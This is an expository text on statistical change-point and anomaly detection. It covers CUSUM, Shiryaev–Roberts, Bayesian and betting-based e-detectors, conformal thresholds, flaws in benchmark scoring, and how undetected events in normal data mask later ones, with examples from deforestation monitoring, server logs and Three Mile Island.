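| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

One image is enough to detect the felled hillside, because its reading is seven standard deviations below the forecast. Xie and colleagues note that the single-reading rule is optimal for a different goal, maximising the chance of an alarm at the moment the change occurs.

When false alarms are rare, no rule can have a delay much shorter than the logarithm of the average run length divided by D, the average log-likelihood ratio after the change. For a shift of θ standard deviations, D is θ²/2. Making false alarms ten times rarer should therefore add ln 10/0.5, or about 4.6 steps, to the delay for a shift of one standard deviation. The calculated delays rise by about this much, from 10.25 steps at a run length of 1,000 to 14.83 at 10,000.

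Small shifts take much longer to detect. At a run length of 1,000, the delay rises from 10 steps to 31 if the shift is half a standard deviation, and to 243 if it is a tenth of a standard deviation. Xie and colleagues illustrate CUSUM with one simulated series that shifts by this smaller amount, and detect the change after 60 steps with a threshold of 2. They were lucky to detect it so soon, because Moustakides and colleagues find average delays of more than 200 steps at almost the same threshold.

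CUSUM's ability to detect a shift also depends on the size of shift it was designed for. If the designer expects a shift of 1 and the real one is μ, W changes by μ − 0.5 per step on average while it is above zero. A shift smaller than 0.5 therefore sets off an alarm only by chance. Undetected events in the normal-operation set can also make a shift this hard to detect, by moving the forecast towards the event or inflating the standard deviation.

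### Adding up every possible starting date

CUSUM uses only the starting date that best fits the data. The *Shiryaev–Roberts* procedure adds up the evidence for every possible starting date:

R_t = (1 + R_(t−1)) · f₁(x_t)/f₀(x_t), starting from R₀ = 0

The 1 stands for the possibility that the change began with the latest reading. The alarm sounds when R_t reaches a threshold A. Like CUSUM, the procedure assumes that f₀ and f₁ are known, that the readings are independent, and that there is one abrupt, lasting change from f₀ to f₁. It doesn't assume anything about when the change is likely to happen.

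Shiryaev–Roberts is optimal for a change in the distant future, after the operator has restarted the monitor following many false alarms. Moustakides and colleagues compared the average delays of the two procedures in both situations, at a run length of 1,000.

| Shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM, worst case | Shiryaev–Roberts, worst case | CUSUM, distant change | Shiryaev–Roberts, distant change |
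|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 30.6 | 34.1 | 28.0 | 27.4 |
| 0.1 | 243 | 299 | 206 | 194 |
| 0.01 | 819 | 955 | 683 | 485 |

For a shift of one standard deviation, the two procedures differ by less than one step. The choice between them matters only for shifts so small that both take hundreds of steps to detect them.

### Bayesian online change-point detection

Sometimes the designer doesn't know what the data will look like after a change. In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Adams and MacKay (2007) replace f₁ with a range of possibilities, each with a prior probability. Their method calculates a probability for every possible value of r, the time since the last change-point, which they call the "run length". This is different from the average run length between false alarms.

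At each step, r either grows by one or returns to zero. The probability that it returns to zero is the hazard H, which is 1/250 if changes come every 250 steps on average. The update works as follows:

1. For each possible r, use only the readings since that change-point to predict the next reading.
2. Multiply the current probability of r by the density this prediction gave to the actual reading.
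3. Assign a share 1 − H of the result to r + 1, and the remaining share H to zero.
4. Rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a long run of readings has had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean after a change would follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. With H = 1/250, the initial probability that a new run has just begun is 0.4%. The next reading is 4, which has a density of about 0.00013 under the old run and about 0.058 under a new one, so the probability of a new run jumps to 63%. If the following reading is also 4, the probability that the old run is continuing falls below 0.1%. If it is 0 instead, that probability rises to about 97%, and the monitor treats the 4 as a stray reading.

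Adams and MacKay assume that readings between two change-points are independent and share one distribution, and that knowing this distribution does not help predict the one that follows it. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) adds that the chance of a change can depend on the time since the last one but not on the earlier data. These assumptions suit a machine that switches between unrelated settings. They are less suitable if the system returns to a familiar state, because the method doesn't use what it learned there before, or if the system drifts gradually, because there is no single change-point.

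The three demonstrations used measurements from a well being drilled, daily share returns from 1972 to 1975, and the dates of coal-mining disasters over 111 years. In the well data, the estimated run length dropped to zero at the visible jumps. Adams and MacKay did not measure false alarms or detection delay. The method has no alarm rule, so the operator has to choose how probable a change must be before raising an alarm. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* applies the same update to the forest plots in Myanmar, with a constant chance of a change at every step.

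### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

Nobody can write down f₀ and f₁ for a stream of customer reviews, but statisticians can still control false alarms by treating detection as a betting game. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes this approach for statistical tests in general. At each step, a bettor stakes money against the claim that nothing has changed. The only bets allowed are those that return no more than the stake on average if the claim is true. No strategy can reliably make money in that case, so a bettor who becomes rich has evidence against the claim.

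The likelihood ratio f₁/f₀ is an allowed bet, since its average under f₀ is exactly 1. It is also the bet that makes wealth grow fastest when f₁ is correct. But someone who started with a single unit and bet this way for years before the change would have almost nothing left when it came. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, therefore give the bettor one new unit at every step, which starts a new game. The total wealth is an *e-detector*:

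M_t = L_t · (M_(t−1) + 1), starting from M₀ = 0

Here L_t is the return on each unit staked at step t. With L_t = f₁/f₀, this is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure.

The guarantee holds because, if nothing has changed, each unit invested is worth at most 1 on average whenever the bettor stops. The average wealth at the alarm therefore can't exceed the average number of units invested. The bettor invests one unit per step, so that number is the average run length. If the alarm sounds when wealth reaches 1/α, the average run length must be at least 1/α. CUSUM corresponds to counting only the game with the most wealth. The total across all games is at least as large, so CUSUM never sounds the alarm sooner and the guarantee covers it too. Setting h = ln 1000 therefore ensures an average run length of at least 1,000 steps.

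Shin and colleagues tested the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. They followed the points difference in each game and looked for a rise in its average from −1 or less to more than 1. A simple bet of this kind would be

L = 1 + 0.01 · (x + 1)

where x is the points difference. A 20-point win multiplies the stake by 1.21 and a 20-point defeat by 0.81. If the expected difference is −1 or less, the bet makes no money on average, whatever the shape of the distribution. Their own bets also adapt to how much the results vary. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the monitor detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

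Shin and colleagues still assume that, before the change, the points difference never exceeds 80 and, given all earlier results, its expected value in each game is at most −1. The games don't have to be independent or follow the same distribution. But if the team's ordinary average is 0, the bettor can grow rich without any change.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require ordinary behaviour to be specified so exactly. A bettor plays a separate set of games against every candidate for the ordinary distribution, and the monitor uses the smallest total. An alarm means that no single candidate fits the whole record. The monitor needs enough data from before the change, because a stream that changed at the start looks the same as one that never changed.

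A detector can have a long average run length and still often raise false alarms early. For example, a rule that sounds an alarm at once half the time and otherwise waits 2,000 steps has an average run length of about 1,000. Ramdas (2026) proves in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that e-detectors avoid this problem, because with a threshold of b, the probability of a false alarm within t steps is at most t/b. A threshold of 1,000 therefore allows at most a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 100 steps.

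A stricter requirement limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Saha and Ramdas meet it by giving later games less starting money, but the detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

### Learning what to bet on

A monitor of text or images also has to discover what kind of change to look for. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the bettor learn this from the stream. They begin with a calibration set of 30 observations from ordinary operation. After a short initial period without bets, the monitor repeats these steps:

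1. Turn each past observation into a list of numbers.
2. Find the date that best divides the past stream into "before" and "after".
3. Train a classifier to tell the two parts apart.
4. Score the next observation with the classifier, and subtract the average score of the calibration set. The difference is the return r.
5. Update the wealth: M_t = (1 + M_(t−1)) · (1 + 0.5r).

If the classifier scores the new observation 0.8 and the calibration set averages 0.5, r is 0.3 and the wealth grows by 15%, in addition to the new unit. When nothing has changed, the "before" and "after" groups differ only by chance, so the classifier should score new and calibration observations alike. The game is fair only if the classifier is trained before the new observation arrives and never on the calibration set.

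A small calibration set makes the game only approximately fair. If the set's average score happens to be 0.04 too low, each bet gains about 2% on average even when nothing is wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore prove the guarantee only in the limit of a large calibration set. In simulations, the average run length exceeded its target in nearly every setting except with the smallest calibration set (10 observations) and the highest target (10,000 steps).

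The team tried several ways of turning observations into numbers. One used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text or image. Another used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to describe past observations in short phrases. A program grouped the phrases into topics and found those that had become more or less common, and the model turned these topics into yes-or-no questions. The answers for each observation became its numbers. An ensemble averaged the wealth of the embedding and question monitors.

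| Stream | Change | Observations before and after | Fastest monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | 50 and 300 | Questions |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | 50 and 300 | Ensemble |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | 50 and 300 | Ensemble |
| Clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes | The vendor updates the AI | 100 and 150 | Ensemble and embeddings |

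On the reviews, the question monitor was only slightly slower than one given the true direction of the change in advance. It soon arrived at questions such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. A fixed monitor built from a written description of the same change was slow, which suggests that even a designer who foresees a change may struggle to write a description that works well with an embedding model. On the yellow bills, however, a fixed monitor of this kind was among the fastest after the ensemble and the question monitor.

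The clinical notes came from rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, and nobody knew exactly what the update had changed. The answers to the monitor's questions suggested that the new drafts contained less superfluous material. Across 46 questions on that theme, the average share of notes for which the answer was "yes" fell from 79% to 60%. Many of the rheumatologists reported the same improvement, but their reports are not fully independent evidence, because Zhou and colleagues used clinicians' reports to define the themes. The monitor was also expensive for such short streams. Its median cost was $13.59 per stream of notes and between $1.64 and $3.42 per stream for the others.

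There is less evidence on false alarms for the question monitor than for the others. Zhou and colleagues ran the monitors that do not use a language model on 100 unchanged streams for each of the three artificial changes, and the monitors' average run lengths were consistent with the targets. They argue that the result carries over to the question monitor because it uses the same betting procedure, but they did not run that monitor on unchanged streams.

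### When observations depend on one another

Every stream in these experiments was drawn at random from a pool of reviews, photographs or notes, so it did not preserve the order in which real observations arrive. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Yao Xie (2026) argues that order matters for deployed language models. People adapt their prompts to earlier answers, and feedback or tool output becomes part of the next request. Two successive exchanges may therefore be far more alike than two chosen at random.

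Dependence between readings makes weak evidence of a change look stronger than it is. Suppose each hillside reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, perhaps because wet months tend to follow wet months. Over a long period, the sum of the readings has three times the variance it would have if they were independent. By a standard approximation, the average run length of CUSUM with h = 6.9 before a false alarm falls from about 6,300 steps to fewer than 100.

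Xie suggests monitoring for a change in the distribution of each new score given the past. For the hillside, the program would predict that each shortfall will be half the previous one and add up only the remainders, x_t − 0.5x_(t−1). These remainders are independent if the correlation halves with each step. But the prediction also subtracts part of any lasting shift. A shift of one standard deviation raises the average remainder by only 0.5, while the standard deviation of the remainders is 0.87. The effective shift is therefore 0.58 standard deviations, and the delay is roughly three times as long as for independent readings.

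Betting has the same requirement in another form, since each bet must be fair given everything that has happened so far. A basketball team with an overall average of −1 may have winning streaks during which its expected result is positive. A bettor who raises the stakes during those streaks can make money even though the team has not changed. Xie's article, a discussion piece without experiments, leaves open how to predict the next score in a conversation well enough for the bets to be fair.

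## Setting the threshold and testing the monitor

The thresholds used so far, such as three standard deviations, are conventions. A better starting point is the number of alarms people can investigate. Suppose a company's monitor scores a million network connections a day, and five of them belong to break-ins. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. If it also flags four of those five connections, only about 4 of its 1,004 alarms, or 0.4%, are real.

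The share of alarms that are real is the monitor's *precision*:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of observations that are events, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When events are this rare, precision depends mostly on f. Catching all five break-ins would raise precision only to 0.5%, while cutting f to 0.01% would raise it to 3.8%.

If the security team has time for 20 false alarms a day, f has to be 0.002%. With normally distributed errors, the threshold then rises from 3.3 to 4.3 standard deviations, and the monitor misses more events. A break-in with an average score of 4 would exceed the lower threshold 76% of the time but the higher one only 40% of the time. For a monitor that accumulates evidence, the team would set the average run length instead of f.

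### Thresholds from past scores

A threshold of 4.3 standard deviations relies on the normal curve in the range where real errors are least likely to follow it. The *conformal p-value* replaces the curve with a count. The monitor keeps the scores of n observations from ordinary operation, called reference scores, and compares each new score with them:

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

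If 2 of 99 reference scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 3/100, or 0.03. The monitor raises an alarm when p is at or below the chosen false-alarm rate.

If the new and reference observations are drawn in the same way, an ordinary observation has at most an α chance of receiving a p-value of α or less. This is because the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. With 99 reference scores, for example, it lands in the top three 3% of the time. The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores and any model, but a poor model catches few events.

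With n reference scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 scores, and the security team's 0.002% needs at least 49,999.

Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over all the reference sets the team might have collected. With 999 scores and a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the highest reference score, which may be low by luck. There is a 5% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms a day. With 9,999 scores, there is a 5% chance that it is above 0.16%.

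An unlucky reference set affects every p-value calculated from it. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that this dependence breaks Fisher's combination test, a standard way of pooling p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outliers. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works. It limits the *false discovery rate*, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the expected proportion of false rejections, or here the expected share of alarms that are false. The procedure has three steps:

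1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, where α is the acceptable false discovery rate.
3. Flag the k observations with the smallest p-values.

This matches what the security team cares about, but it needs far more data. Flagging four connections in a million with a false discovery rate of 10% requires all four p-values to be at most 0.0000004, which takes about 2.5 million reference scores.

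### Separate data and separate contexts

The reference scores must come from data that the model was not fitted to, because a model's errors are smaller on its training data. In the extreme case, a network that has memorised the reference observations gives each of them a score of zero. Almost every new observation then gets the lowest possible p-value and sets off an alarm.

The effect is large even for a seasonal curve. Suppose the forester fits a curve with eight coefficients to 24 images, and the noise has variance σ². The curve partly follows the noise, so the squared residuals on those images average about σ²(1 − 8/24). On new images they average about σ²(1 + 8/24), because the noise that the curve followed now adds to the error. A threshold set at three standard deviations of the old residuals is only 2.1 standard deviations of the new ones. The false-alarm rate is then about 3.4%,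 instead of the 0.27% the forester expects.

A statistician can correct for this with a simple formula when the model is a simple curve, but there is no equally simple formula for a neural network, so the usual remedy is to hold back some of the data. With five years of images, the forester could fit the model to the first three, take reference scores from the fourth and test the monitor on the fifth. But the fourth year supplies only 12 scores, so no p-value can be below 1/13, or 7.7%. To get smaller p-values, the forester would have to pool scores from many hillsides, and neighbouring hillsides add less information than independent ones would because they share the same weather.

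Reference data from one season may also not represent another. Suppose the errors at a pumping station are twice as large in busy hours as in quiet ones, and busy hours supply a tenth of the readings. A single threshold with an overall false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives a rate of about 1% in busy hours and almost zero in quiet ones. In quiet hours an error has to reach 5.2 standard deviations to set off an alarm, although a threshold of 3.3 would give a rate of 0.1%.

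The water company could compare each score only with reference scores from the same kind of hour, but it would then need 999 reference scores for each kind. It could instead pool the standardised errors from all hours, which works only if the spread estimated for each hour is right. Either way, unrecognised events among the reference scores would raise the threshold.

### Testing with planted events

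Real events are usually too rare to measure a detection rate from, so testers plant artificial ones. If a monitor misses 5% of events, its chance of catching 59 in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So if a monitor catches all 59 planted events, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 5%. If it misses one, the tester needs 93 planted events to conclude the same. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the tester needs 299 planted events with no misses.

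A monitor that always sounds an alarm would catch all 59 events, so the tester also needs ordinary data to check for false alarms. By the same calculation, 2,995 independent ordinary observations without a false alarm support a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

These figures assume that the tester decides the number of trials in advance and reports every series. A monitor with a 5% miss rate has a 39% chance of missing nothing in at least one of ten series of 59 trials. Ramdas and colleagues describe the same problem in science, where researchers keep collecting data until a result becomes significant. In a 2012 survey they cite, 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

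The conclusion also applies only to events like the planted ones. Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, caused failures in a test installation of a commercial storage system by cutting off disks, blocking or slowing the network links of servers, and killing storage processes. A server failure disturbs measurements across the whole system, whereas a killed process barely changes them because the system redistributes its work. Catching 59 server failures would therefore be little evidence that a monitor can detect killed processes.

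Planted events can also be too easy to find. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) tried to avoid this by replacing a single right step with a left one in recordings of a person with an uneven walk, so the planted event was a real step. Nine out of ten volunteers could find it by careful inspection.

### Trivial and mislabelled events

Researchers usually compare monitors on public benchmarks, which are collections of recordings with labelled events. Wu and Keogh examined four popular benchmarks, from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and a large internet company, and recommended abandoning all of them.

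In 316 of the 367 Yahoo series, Wu and Keogh could pick out the labelled events with one line of basic code, such as a rule that flags any unusually large jump. They used the labels to search for the best constants for each series. The result shows that the events are easy to separate, but nobody could have set those thresholds in advance.

Other labels were wrong or incomplete. Numenta's record of New York taxi demand has five labelled events, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more that deserved a label, including Independence Day and a street protest, so a monitor that found only those seven would have scored zero. Wu and Keogh also traced the event labelled as the New York marathon to the clocks changing that day.

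In some NASA recordings, a single event fills more than half of the test data. In the Yahoo series, the last event often comes near the end, so a program that always flags the final reading has a good chance of being right.

### Credit for a whole event

Events in these collections often last hundreds of readings, and one flag may be enough to alert an operator. A scoring rule called *point adjustment* therefore counts every reading in an event as caught if the monitor flags any one of them. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which the adjustment raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 for the same predictions.

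Random guessing also scores well under this rule. Suppose a recording has 100,000 readings and ten events of 500 readings each, and a program flags 1% of all readings at random. The program has a 99% chance of hitting any given event at least once, and point adjustment then turns about five correct flags into 500. The table shows the program's approximate F1 under several rules.

| Scoring rule | What counts as caught | F1 for random flags |
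|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | Each flagged reading | 0.02 |
| Point adjustment | The whole event, after one flag | 0.91 |
| Point adjustment with a delay limit | The whole event, if a flag comes in its first 10 readings | 0.15 |
| PA%K, with K = 20 | The whole event, if at least 20% of it is flagged | 0.02 |
| Composite F-score | One event, but precision still counts single readings | 0.10 |
| Event-based F1 | One event, weighed against each false flag | 0.02 |

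*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed the problem on real benchmarks. On SWaT, a recording from a water treatment plant, random scores had an F1 of 0.216 without the adjustment and 0.969 with it. With the adjustment, random scores beat the published methods in the comparison on every dataset but one. The paper proposed PA%K as a remedy. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the composite F-score when one warning during an event is enough.

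Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested eleven replacements for point adjustment. The main test used the UCR archive, a set of 250 series with one event each, which Wu and Keogh built to avoid the older faults. Lyu counted how often random scores reached at least 90% of the best result from six real detectors. With a single random attempt, this happened in at most 11% of the series under any measure.

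The measures differed much more when Lyu kept the best of 41 random attempts. Random scores then reached the 90% mark in 98% of the series under affiliation F1, which gives credit for flags near an event. They did so in 60% to 64% under measures based on the ROC curve, which reflect how often a reading from the event scores higher than an ordinary one, and in 8% under VUS-PR, which uses precision and allows for slightly early or late flags. Random flags can't achieve much precision when a typical event fills only 0.34% of the series. A researcher who trains a network many times and reports the best run benefits from luck in the same way.

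*Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) subtracts the score expected from a random detector:

adjusted score = (score − random score) / (best possible score − random score)

If random flags would earn 0.60 and the maximum is 1, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.50.

### Simple methods against deep ones

*The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) introduced TSB-AD, a benchmark of 1,070 series selected from 40 datasets. According to the paper's project page, Liu and Paparrizos kept 259 of the 367 Yahoo series and 28 of Numenta's 58. They used existing detectors to help judge whether labels were sound, which may favour events those detectors can already find.

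Liu and Paparrizos compared 40 detectors by VUS-PR. On recordings of a single measurement, the best was Sub-PCA, a statistical method that describes short stretches of the series as combinations of a few common patterns and flags stretches that fit badly. Statistical methods made up more than half of the top twelve. Neural networks did better on recordings with several measurements, although ordinary principal component analysis remained near the top. Large pretrained forecasting models were good at finding single odd points but did poorly on long events.

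These rankings leave out the choice of threshold. Liu and Paparrizos treat it as a separate problem and score detectors either across all possible thresholds or at the best one, chosen afterwards. The test also uses information that a live monitor would not yet have. As *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) explains, the detector has the complete series in advance, and the program rescales each reading using the mean and spread of the whole series.

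The storage-system benchmark from Stanzione and colleagues has 215 series of 171 measurements each. They trained neural networks on 83 series without failures and compared 18 detectors. Four networks ranked highest, but a simple clustering method without this training was statistically tied with them. The networks were better at finding faint failures, such as one lost disk, and the clustering method at finding failures that disturbed the whole system. The three detectors they examined further were hardly better than chance at identifying the affected measurements, so an engineer would still have to search for the cause of an alarm.

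Simple methods also did well in *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026). A baseline that measures only how much recent readings vary had an average rank of 4.00 on precision-based measures, ahead of deep detectors. Two pretrained models that the researchers adapted to detect anomalies did better, with average ranks of 3.77 and 2.13. The first had ranked 7.47 before this change.

Complex models may have little chance to outperform simpler ones on these benchmarks. Pinet, Cumin and colleagues (2026), in *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate*, searched 373 longer events in eight standard benchmarks for cases like the two disagreeing thermometers, where each reading is unremarkable and only the combination is odd. They found none. In every event, at least one measurement moved more than three standard deviations from its recent average.

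That test is easy to pass by chance, since an event lasting 100 readings on 38 channels would contain about ten such deviations even if nothing were wrong. How long the deviations lasted is stronger evidence. In six of the eight benchmarks, at least half of the events had a deviating measurement for 89% to 100% of their duration.

*Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) suggests focusing on the types of anomaly that are likely to need complex models. Pinet and colleagues built artificial data with anomalies of this kind, in which only the relationship between channels changes. Detectors that treated each channel separately did no better than chance, while those that combined channels found the events. Even on this data, a simple linear autoencoder outperformed two recent deep detectors.

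## How undetected events in the normal data hide later ones

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve on the second reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania opened to let off pressure and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, but not whether it had closed.

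The operators could have worked out that the valve was open from the temperature of the pipe below it. Plant procedures required them to shut a backup valve if the pipe rose above 130°F (54°C). But the relief valve or another one near it had been leaking, and for weeks the pipe had been at around 200°F without anyone shutting the backup valve. On the day of the accident the reading reached 285°F (141°C), and the operators attributed it to the familiar leak and to heat left over from what they thought was a brief opening of the valve. They had no adequate information about how hot the pipe should get after the valve opened.

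The leak was itself an event, but after a few weeks the operators treated it as normal. An expected-change model fitted to data from those weeks would also have learned the leak as normal. It might still have flagged the rise from 200°F to 285°F, but that rise was much smaller than it would have been from a cool pipe.

Events in the normal-operation set are called *contamination*, and their share of the set is the contamination rate. They can widen the monitor's estimate of normal variation, cause the model to predict such events, and raise the alarm threshold.

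### A wider spread

Suppose one of the forester's five Julys included a felling that nobody noticed, and the readings are 0.78, 0.78, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.66. Without the last reading, the average is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so a new felling that lowers greenness to 0.66 scores −7. With it, the average falls to 0.772 and the standard deviation rises to 0.059. The same felling now scores −1.9, and an alarm set at −3 does not go off. The score shrinks mainly because the standard deviation nearly triples, while the gap between the new reading and the average shrinks by only a fifth.

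A bigger event would not escape this. Let every ordinary reading be 0 and let a share ε of the readings be events of size M. The average is then εM and the standard deviation is M√(ε(1 − ε)), so a new event of the same size scores

(M − εM) / (M√(ε(1 − ε))) = √((1 − ε)/ε)

The table gives the score of a new event the same size as the old ones. The event size M cancels out because larger events widen the spread in proportion. With 10% contamination the score is 3.0, and any variation among the ordinary readings lowers it further.

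| Contamination rate | Event of 5 ordinary standard deviations | Event of 10 | Event of any size, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | No limit |
| 0.1% | 4.9 | 9.5 | 31.6 |
| 1% | 4.4 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

An event much larger than the earlier ones can still stand out. If 10% of the data are earlier events, a new event twice their size can score up to 6.3. But if those earlier events are 10 standard deviations in size, a new event of 5 standard deviations scores only 1.3. Statisticians call it *masking* when earlier events hide later ones in this way.

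### A model that expects the event

A monitor that fits a normal curve can only respond to contamination by moving the curve or widening it. A more flexible model can fit the ordinary readings closely and add the events as a second, rarer kind of normal. If f₀ is the density of ordinary readings and f₁ the density of events, such a model ends up with

(1 − ε)f₀(x) + εf₁(x)

This limits the evidence that any observation can provide. The likelihood ratio for an event is now f₁(x) divided by the expression above. That expression is at least εf₁(x), so the ratio is at most 1/ε.

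The CUSUM monitor described earlier adds up the logarithms of these ratios and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold such as 6.9. With a clean model, a felling that lowers readings by seven standard deviations typically adds 24.5 in a single reading, enough to raise the alarm at once. With 5% contamination, no reading can add more than ln 20, or 3.0. If the total starts at zero, the monitor then needs at least three images, however severe the damage. With monthly images, the alarm therefore comes at least two months later than it could with a clean model, and a disturbance that shows in only one or two images cannot trigger it. With 1% contamination, the limit is 4.6 per reading, and two images may be enough.

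How fully a neural network learns the events depends on its training. Many forecasters and autoencoders learn by reducing squared error, which gives events far more weight than their share of the data. If 1% of readings have residuals ten times the usual size at some point in training, they account for about half of the total squared error then, and the network can cut the total sharply by learning to predict or reconstruct them.

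### A threshold set by past events

Even a model that ranks every event above every ordinary case can fail if the reference scores contain events. Suppose a monitor has 1,000 reference scores, and 50 of them belong to events. A new event with a middling score for its kind ranks above all the ordinary cases but below 25 of the old events. Its conformal p-value is

(1 + 25) / 1,001 ≈ 0.026

With a clean reference set it would have been about 0.001. If the chosen false-alarm rate is 1%, the monitor misses the event.

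A new event gets a p-value of 1% or less only if at most nine of the 50 old events score higher. About one in five new events meets this condition. More generally, when the contamination rate ε is well above the chosen false-alarm rate α and events score higher than ordinary cases, the detection rate is roughly α/ε.

In this idealised case, the monitor still catches every event if ε is below α, because the threshold then falls among the ordinary scores. So whether contamination is rare enough to be harmless depends on how strict the alarm is. The security team's false-alarm rate was only 0.002%. If an unnoticed break-in had supplied 100 of a million reference connections, or 0.01%, the monitor would flag only about one in five similar connections afterwards.

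Small reference sets are just as vulnerable to this problem. With 100 reference scores and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a single undetected event among them would hide about half of later events like it. This matters for AI-model monitors that use small trusted sets, and for any monitor that keeps adding recent observations to its reference data.

### Silence that looks like safety

In all three calculations, the monitor raises fewer alarms than it should. False alarms often become rarer too. With 50 events among the 1,000 reference scores, for example, the 1% threshold lies above every ordinary score in the set, so ordinary cases hardly ever trigger an alarm. An operator therefore can't tell from a lack of alarms whether no events are occurring or the monitor has learned to treat them as normal.

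Checking the false-alarm rate on more data from the same period would not reveal the problem. If 5% of those data are also events, the monitor flags about a fifth of the events, or 1% of the data, which is the rate it was designed to flag. A tester who believes the data are clean would count all these real detections as false alarms.

Planted test events would reveal this problem only if they resemble the undetected events in the normal data, because a flexible model that has learned to expect one kind of failure may still react strongly to another.

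### When contamination causes false alarms

Contamination can also make a monitor raise too many false alarms if it shifts the forecast but not the spread. Suppose the forester takes the July average from the five contaminated years but the standard deviation, 0.02, from a neighbouring hillside with no fellings. The forecast is then 0.772, and the monitor raises an alarm below 0.712 or above 0.832. An undisturbed July, which still averages 0.80, exceeds the upper limit about 5.5% of the time, whereas the forester expected a false-alarm rate of 0.27%. The monitor would still catch a felling that lowered the July value to 0.66, which scores −5.6.

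A fixed number of alarms has a similar effect. If a team investigates the 20 highest scores every day, masking cannot reduce its workload. Ordinary cases replace the masked events in the top 20, so the team finds that most of the alarms it investigates are false.

Too many alarms can hide an event as effectively as too few. A shift supervisor at Three Mile Island testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room.

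### Contaminated server logs

*ContraLog* (Dietz, Klede and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which misses and false alarms both rose. The monitor reads logs from the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), which stores large files in blocks across many machines. All the messages about one block form a session. In a normal session, three machines typically receive a copy of the block and confirm it, and the system records where the copies are.

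The monitor scores a session in two ways:

- A neural network hides each message in turn and predicts a numerical summary of it from the rest of the session. The score is high when the prediction is poor.
- The monitor compares each message with the most similar one in a random sample of training sessions. The score is high when even the closest match is distant.

The detector takes the average and maximum of each score over the session, standardises these and combines them. The threshold is set so that 95% of a separate set of ordinary sessions score below it. The standardisation uses medians, which hardly change when a few per cent of the data are events, so a wider spread is unlikely to be the main problem here.

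The comparison with the closest match looks more vulnerable. Some messages, such as those about a block that belongs to no file, appear only in abnormal sessions. If one such session gets into the sample, the next message of that kind will closely match it and get a low score.

Dietz and colleagues contaminated the training data by relabelling some abnormal sessions as normal. They left the test set unchanged, with 3,235 normal and 3,235 abnormal sessions. The false-alarm rates in the last column follow from other figures in the paper, which does not report the rates themselves.

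| Contamination | Detection rate | Precision | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.6% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 5% |
| 3% | 65.0% | 84.6% | 73.5% | 12% |
| 5% | 60.0% | 64.4% | 62.1% | 33% |

Dietz and colleagues describe the loss as moderate up to 2% and more pronounced from 3%. At 5%, the monitor was nearly useless by this measure, since raising an alarm on every session in a balanced test set would give an F1 of 66.7%.

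Most of the damage came from false alarms, and the paper does not explain why. Undetected events in the data used to set the threshold should have raised it, making false alarms rarer. The test sessions are more recent than those used for training and for setting the threshold, and contaminated training may have made the network worse at predicting ordinary sessions from this later period.

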